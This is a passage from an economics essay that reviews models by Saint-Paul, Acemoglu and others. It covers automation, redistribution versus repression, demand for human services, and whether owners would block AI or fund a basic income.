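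If the state can only regulate automation, it chooses the level that maximises total wages. Owners as a group would then keep people in jobs that individual firms would rather automate. This gives something like neo-Fordism a better motive than consumer demand, though the state has to enforce the arrangement. An old precedent is the story, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, that the Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it because the poor needed the work.

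The state can also pay workers off or repress them. Paying them off becomes more expensive as automation advances, whereas repression costs a fixed share of output. Once machines earn nearly all income, the best tax rate from the owners' point of view is 50 per cent, and they prefer repression if

(1 − χ)(1 − R) > α / (4β)

Here χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds despite repression, and R is the share of output that repression costs. The number α measures how much workers value public spending, and β measures how strongly the rewards of a successful revolt attract them.

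In one of the paper's examples, χ is 5 per cent, R is 65 per cent, α is 4 and β is 3.25. Owners who choose repression can expect to keep about 33 per cent of output. Owners who redistribute keep 50 per cent after tax, but their regime has only a 62 per cent chance of surviving each period, so they can expect about 31 per cent. Owners therefore choose repression, even though it uses up nearly two-thirds of output.

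The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that generous transfers still leave a serious risk of revolt. If a 50 per cent tax removed that risk entirely, redistribution would clearly be the better choice for the state. Acemoglu and colleagues find that redistribution can last where the threat of revolt is weak. Otherwise the state represses from the start, or redistributes for a while and switches to repression once enough capital has accumulated. New kinds of work for people do not change this result.

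The danger remains under democracy. Workers in the model vote for the highest tax rate the state can collect in practice (its tax capacity). In a highly automated economy, the owners gain from a coup if repression would leave them more than the tax does. With χ at 5 per cent and R at 30 per cent, that happens once tax capacity exceeds about 34 per cent. This is a serious problem for the social-democratic scenario. Tax capacity and transfers are low if owners can hide their capital or move it abroad. Stopping them lets the state pay people more, but it also gives the owners a reason to overthrow the state.

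The model also gives a reason to doubt that clientelism would last, because owners stop buying support as they accumulate robots. An underclass without transfers, as in the rentier scenario, then looks more likely. However, Acemoglu and colleagues treat the owners as one group with a single interest. Roman patrons competed with one another, and a robot owner who needs followers against a rival has a reason to keep paying them.

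In such conflicts, the Mexican state repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, whereas the American authorities compensated miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. The political scientist Boix expects that AI may polarise advanced democracies, but thinks that this need not erode democracy.

### When nobody pays

In the Malthusian scenario, nobody redistributes income, wages fall below the cost of staying alive, and the population shrinks until only the robot owners are left. Saint-Paul mentions war, famine and epidemics briefly in a footnote. The scenario requires a government that lets people die, and he thinks an undemocratic one might, citing the thirty million deaths in China's Great Leap Forward.

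He expects this in some dictatorships and in relatively poor countries, while Western welfare states would escape it if they could withstand migration pressure. The survivors in the poor countries might then become richer than people in the West, because fewer of them would share the robots. They would need to have few children, or each inheritance would shrink until it was barely enough to live on. They would also need secure property rights, without looting or corruption.

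This overtaking seems unlikely. A country with a tenth as many robots per head as France would have to lose more than nine-tenths of its people, and none of its robots, to get ahead. It would also struggle to catch up through growth. Poor countries can grow fast today by importing capital and know-how that make their underused workers more productive, but Trammell points out that full automation removes this advantage. The population might not shrink that much, because people the robot economy does not need could farm and trade among themselves, unless robot owners outbid them for the land.

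Wages also collapse in the virtual scenario, but the cost of living falls too, so people survive without transfers. Better farming makes food cheap. Virtual reality replaces, at little or no cost, travel, entertainment and part of what people want from housing. Someone in a bare flat could put on Microsoft's HoloLens glasses and see luxurious furniture and old masters on the walls. CNRS News suggests virtual holidays with a heat lamp for the sun and a cheap fan for the breeze.

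Goods that people buy for status are harder to replace. Saint-Paul notes that millions of tourists pay for expensive trips only to photograph the Mona Lisa or the Taj Mahal, and that a perfect virtual visit, free and without crowds, would probably not satisfy them. He thinks necessity could still push people to seek recognition elsewhere, for example by doing well at video games. That is plausible, since designers can create any number of games to be good at. Food, medicine and a warm room are a bigger problem. If robot owners compete for the land and energy needed to provide them, the prices of these necessities may fall more slowly than wages, and the virtual scenario then becomes the Malthusian one.

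Virtual goods might matter most when combined with transfers. They would let a government or a rich patron satisfy more people with the same money, which amounts to a higher α in Acemoglu and colleagues' formula. If α rises from 4 to 5 in their example, the owners no longer choose repression.

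## Consumer demand, human services and the middle class

### When customers want a person

Some patients would want a human nurse even if a robot could do the same work, and some parents and diners may feel the same about teachers and waiters. If customers will pay more for a human, a robot is not a full substitute, and the wage can exceed the robot's user cost. A restaurant that could run a robot waiter for €200 a month might pay a person €1,000 if a human waiter brought in an extra €800.

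Saint-Paul's 2017 essay makes no separate argument about consumer demand for human services, and CNRS News assumes that people fully accept the robots. Saint-Paul does not extend his point about tourists and the Mona Lisa to nurses or waiters.

Demand for human services raises everyone's pay only if it is large enough to employ all the people who would otherwise compete with robots. A few well-paid waiters would not refute Saint-Paul, because if more people need work than there are jobs for which customers insist on a human, they will compete for those jobs until the wage falls back to €200.

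In the small model of robot wages, there are 100 workers and robots hold the wage at 0.53. If people always spend a fifth of their income on services that they accept only from other people, the wage stays at 0.53 until capital and robots together reach 400. These services then employ all 100 workers, and the wage starts to grow with the economy. When capital and robots reach 800, the wage is 1.06, double what it would be without this spending. Labour's share of income never falls below 20 per cent. If people spend only 2 per cent of their income on such services, the wage does not start to rise until capital and robots reach 4,900.

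So a fairly modest taste for human service would overturn Saint-Paul's conclusion about wages, if people keep that taste as they get richer. The owners' tastes matter most because they have most of the money in his scenario.

It is hard to know how strong the preference for human service is. A patient who prefers a nurse because robots are clumsy will switch when robots improve. Passengers and shoppers got used to turnstiles and scanners. The slow spread of robot carers in Japan, which Askenazy cites, may reflect only the price or quality of the machines. The preference is probably most durable where the relationship is a large part of what people are buying, as in psychotherapy or the care of small children.

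### When people have enough of a good

Saint-Paul linked consumer demand to "the end of work" long before his essay on robots. In *Distribution and Growth in an Economy with Limited Needs* (2006), he assumes that people eventually have enough of any one good but always welcome new kinds of goods. A monopoly owns each kind. Workers either make goods or join a knowledge sector that designs new ones. As productivity rises, wages first rise, in what he calls the "Solovian" zone, and then fall, in the "Marxian" zone.

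Wages fall because monopolists raise their prices relative to their costs. People who have nearly enough of a good buy little more of it when it gets cheaper, so monopolists have little reason to charge a low price.

Here is a simplified example. Each person wants at most 10 units of a good, and the price people will pay falls in a straight line to zero at that point. There is one worker for each customer, and each worker makes q units. The monopolist's best price then gives a worker a wage that buys

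q(10 − 2q) / (10 − q)

units of the good. A worker who makes 2 units can buy 1.5 of them, and one who makes 3 can buy 1.7. But at 4 units the wage buys only 1.3, and at 4.5 only 0.8. The monopolist gets the rest.

According to Saint-Paul's 2001 working paper of the same title, the result holds only if higher pay in the knowledge sector attracts a limited number of extra workers. If unions set wages, pay keeps up with productivity and the Marxian zone disappears, but technical progress then reduces employment in goods production. Redistributing profits to production workers always helps the very poorest, even if firms then design fewer new goods, because they have little use for variety. His companion essay, *Will Limited Needs Kill Capitalism?*, uses the same assumptions to explain why "symbol manipulators" might capture the benefits of growth.

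No robot competes with workers in this model. They lose because too few firms compete for customers who already have enough.

### How mass production and the middle class support each other

In *The Educated Class and the Fragility of Consumer Society*, Saint-Paul (2025; first version June 2023) considers people who want more goods but cannot afford them. He assumes a hierarchy of needs, in which people buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, and add further goods as their income rises. The distribution of income therefore determines how many customers each good has.

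Anyone can make a good by a traditional method, which takes cO units of raw (unskilled) labour. One firm also owns a mass-production method that needs less raw labour, cN, plus a fixed staff of skilled people such as managers, engineers and accountants. The firm charges cO, the price at which traditional producers can still just compete. Mass production therefore pays only if

number of customers × (cO − cN) ≥ cost of the skilled staff

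Skilled staff are also customers who can afford goods further up the list. Their spending makes it profitable to mass-produce those goods, which requires more skilled staff. Saint-Paul has in mind the French *cadres*, the managers and professionals who became a large class of consumers after the Second World War.

Because each side supports the other, the same economy can sometimes settle into either of two states. In Saint-Paul's numerical example, skilled people earn 39 per cent of national income in the high state and 3 per cent in the low one. Firms mass-produce about a third fewer goods in the low state, and national income is a fifth lower. Yet total profits are nearly twice as high, because skilled staff cost so little. Makers of necessities gain from the collapse of the middle class, while makers of more sophisticated goods lose.

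Both states are possible only for a fairly narrow range of values, which in the example is between 1.57 and 1.79 units of raw labour per worker. Saint-Paul replies that a small shock can have a very large effect even outside that range. He also notes that some researchers have found falling returns to skill and rising market concentration since 2000, which would fit a move from the high state to the low one. But many other theories could explain both trends.

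In Saint-Paul's model, regulation that forces every firm to hire more managers for the same output can save the middle class, even though it makes firms less efficient. Leaner management can destroy the middle class, and so can education, because a surplus of skilled people lowers their pay and reduces demand for the goods they used to buy. As Saint-Paul puts it, "Too much middle class kills the middle class". In a version of the model that follows families over generations, skills become scarce again after a collapse, skilled pay recovers, and the cycle may repeat.

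He presented this argument at a webinar held by the foundation of the reinsurer SCOR in April 2024, and applied it to the politics of AI. According to the foundation's *The middle-class and the coming risk of collapse of the consumer society* (2024), he saw a risk to industrial society as a whole.

### What happens when AI replaces the skilled staff

In the 2025 paper on AI and oligarchy, Saint-Paul assumes that software can do all the work of skilled workers. Each owner of a mass-production method, whom he calls an oligarch, saves on wages by replacing these workers. But when all the oligarchs do this, skilled wages fall to zero, and the customers for the higher goods disappear.

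Firms still employ raw labour, and its wage does not fall, whereas in the 2017 essay robots can do every kind of work. The former middle class now earns the same as everyone else.

The state can make up for some of the lost demand by taxing profits and paying everyone a universal basic income (UBI). The number of mass-produced goods is then

j* = l / (cO(1 − t) + cN·t)

Here j* is the list position of the last mass-produced good, l is each person's income from raw labour, and t is the tax rate on profits. Making one unit of a good takes cO units of labour with the traditional method and cN with mass production.

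If l = 10, cO = 1 and cN = 0.5, people can afford 10 goods without a tax. The owners make 0.5 on each, 5 in total. A 50 per cent tax on those profits would put 2.5 into the UBI, which people would spend on 2.5 more goods. Selling these makes another 1.25 in profit, half of which also goes into the UBI, and so on. In the end the UBI is 3.33, firms mass-produce 13.3 goods, and profits after tax are 3.33.

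The maker of good 12 gains from this tax, because without it only a few oligarchs could afford the good. The maker of good 5 loses, because everybody would buy good 5 even without the tax. Owners as a group also lose, because each extra unit of income that people receive adds only 0.5 to profits, while the other 0.5 pays for labour.

### Basic income or a ban on AI

In the alternative, which Saint-Paul calls post-Fordism, owners block or curb AI so that skilled people keep their jobs and go on buying. Unlike the PowerPoint presenters in his neo-Fordist scenario, these people do work that firms need, at least while nobody may use AI. In slides for a talk (*Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy*), Saint-Paul (2024) calls the choice "Henry Ford versus Panem et circenses", meaning jobs or bread and circuses.

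To compare the two policies, suppose that without AI 40 per cent of people are skilled and earn 15, while the others earn 10. Firms then mass-produce 15 goods, and skilled staff cost each firm 0.13. The table shows after-tax profits under each policy.

| Policy | Income per person | Profit, good 5 | Profit, good 12 | Profit, good 14 | Total profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI blocked | 15 or 10 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
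| AI, no tax | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| AI, 33% tax | 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 4.0 |
| AI, 50% tax | 13.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.3 |
| AI, 67% tax | 15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2.5 |

Saint-Paul first lets a single "decisive" oligarch choose the policy. This oligarch wants the lowest tax at which people can still afford his product. The maker of good 5 wants AI and no tax, the maker of good 12 wants a tax of 33 per cent, and the maker of good 14 wants about 57 per cent. All three do better with AI and their preferred tax rate than by blocking AI.

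The result changes if the state cannot collect that much. If its tax capacity is 50 per cent, people could never afford good 14 under AI, so the maker of that good would block AI to keep a small profit. The maker of good 12 would still accept AI. In the example, everyone in business prefers AI once tax capacity reaches 67 per cent.

Saint-Paul proves this result for an economy with two levels of skill. When skills vary continuously, he proves it only for owners near the two ends of the list of mass-produced goods. He searched numerically for exceptions in between and found none.

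He then supposes that owners compete by lobbying. Each offers the policymaker a payment that depends on the policy, and the policymaker chooses the policy that brings the highest total payment. The winning policy therefore gives the owners already in business the highest total profits. With no tax, AI raises total profits from 4 to 5. Makers of the first ten goods gain 1.33 between them and can easily outbid the others, who lose 0.33. If lobbying also decides the tax, the makers of necessities keep it at zero, and there is no UBI.

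If people expect popular pressure to force a high tax, the makers of necessities turn against AI. In this example, when the expected tax is above 33 per cent, total profits are lower with AI than without it, so lobbying blocks AI. Makers of some higher goods would now welcome AI, because the UBI would bring them customers, but they can't pay enough to get it. Redistribution that seems likely in advance may therefore never happen. With an expected tax of 50 per cent, unskilled workers get 10 instead of the 13.3 they would have had under AI, while skilled workers keep their 15.

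Owners may also value staying in business for reasons other than profit, perhaps for the status or influence it brings. Saint-Paul adds a fixed benefit, v, for every owner whose firm operates. In the example, untaxed AI is then worth 5 + 10v to the owners and blocking AI is worth 4 + 15v, so they block AI if v is above 0.2. That is less than half of what a maker of necessities earns under untaxed AI. Since many people who build companies seem to care about more than profit, the prediction that lobbying leads to AI without a UBI is not very robust.

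An owner with shares in every firm cares only about total profits and would choose AI with no tax, even without any lobbying. So the conflict between makers of necessities and makers of luxuries matters most where founders or families own single companies.

### Voters, rivals and prices

Saint-Paul assumes that oligarchs hold all the power, partly because he thinks this is realistic and partly to isolate one motive, the owners' interest in keeping their customers. Workers would tax profits simply to get the money, and skilled workers would block AI to protect their pay. He wants to know whether owners would do either to keep their customers. He suggests that a decisive oligarch from higher up the list can represent some worker influence, because that oligarch and the workers both want people to have more to spend.

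But this leaves out the conflict among workers. In the example, unskilled people are better off with AI and any UBI, however small, than with a ban on AI, while skilled people prefer the ban unless the tax reaches 67 per cent. A democracy with an unskilled majority might well choose AI and a high tax. Owners who could not prevent the tax would then have a reason to stop AI first, or to end the democracy, as in the model of repression by Acemoglu and colleagues.

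Post-Fordism may also be easier to enforce than a tax. An owner can try to avoid the tax and leave others to finance the UBI, but while AI is illegal he cannot produce anything without paying skilled staff. This advantage depends on the ban being harder to cheat on than the tax, which is doubtful because a secret AI system that does the accounts seems easier to hide than a factory's profits.

Saint-Paul also assumes that only the existing owner of a mass-production method can use AI to run it, so that owners have no reason to block AI merely to keep out rivals. In practice, AI that replaces a large skilled staff removes one of the main costs of entering a market. If newcomers could use the same methods, competition would push the price from 1 towards 0.5. At 0.5, a person earning 10 could buy 20 goods, more than skilled people could afford before AI. Mass consumption would grow without a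 UBI, and the owners' profits would vanish. The assumption is the paper's most serious weakness as a forecast, though patents, brands and control of data could keep rivals out of some markets.

Even without rivals, the fixed prices matter. In Saint-Paul's account of earlier technologies, falling prices left people with money for new products. His 2025 model removes that step because other firms would get the benefit of a price cut. If the maker of good 5 lowers its price, its customers still buy one unit each and spend the savings on goods further up the list. Henry Ford had the same problem with high wages, which his workers could spend on other firms' goods.

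The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that people buy goods in a strict order. The maker of good 12 cannot win customers by cutting its price, because people who can afford only 10 goods never skip one to buy a cheaper one higher up the order. Real households do skip goods, as when people on low incomes buy smartphones and put off going to the dentist. A firm that AI has made more efficient could therefore keep many of its customers by charging less.

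The evidence on who loses from AI is mixed. America's missing white-collar jobs fit a model in which AI replaces skilled staff. But the wage losses that Edlich and Slok found among the lowest-paid workers do not fit it, because in that model AI does not change the pay of raw labour.

In the example, total income falls only from 16 to 15 when AI arrives without a tax, so "collapse" is also a strong word for what happens to the economy as a whole, although the number of mass-produced goods falls from 15 to 10. The distribution of income changes more. Owners receive a third of it and spend it on a huge variety of things that nobody mass-produces. Making these by traditional methods takes half of all the labour in the economy, up from 40 per cent before AI. The model allows these things to be services, so many of the people providing them could be private nurses, tutors and waiters.
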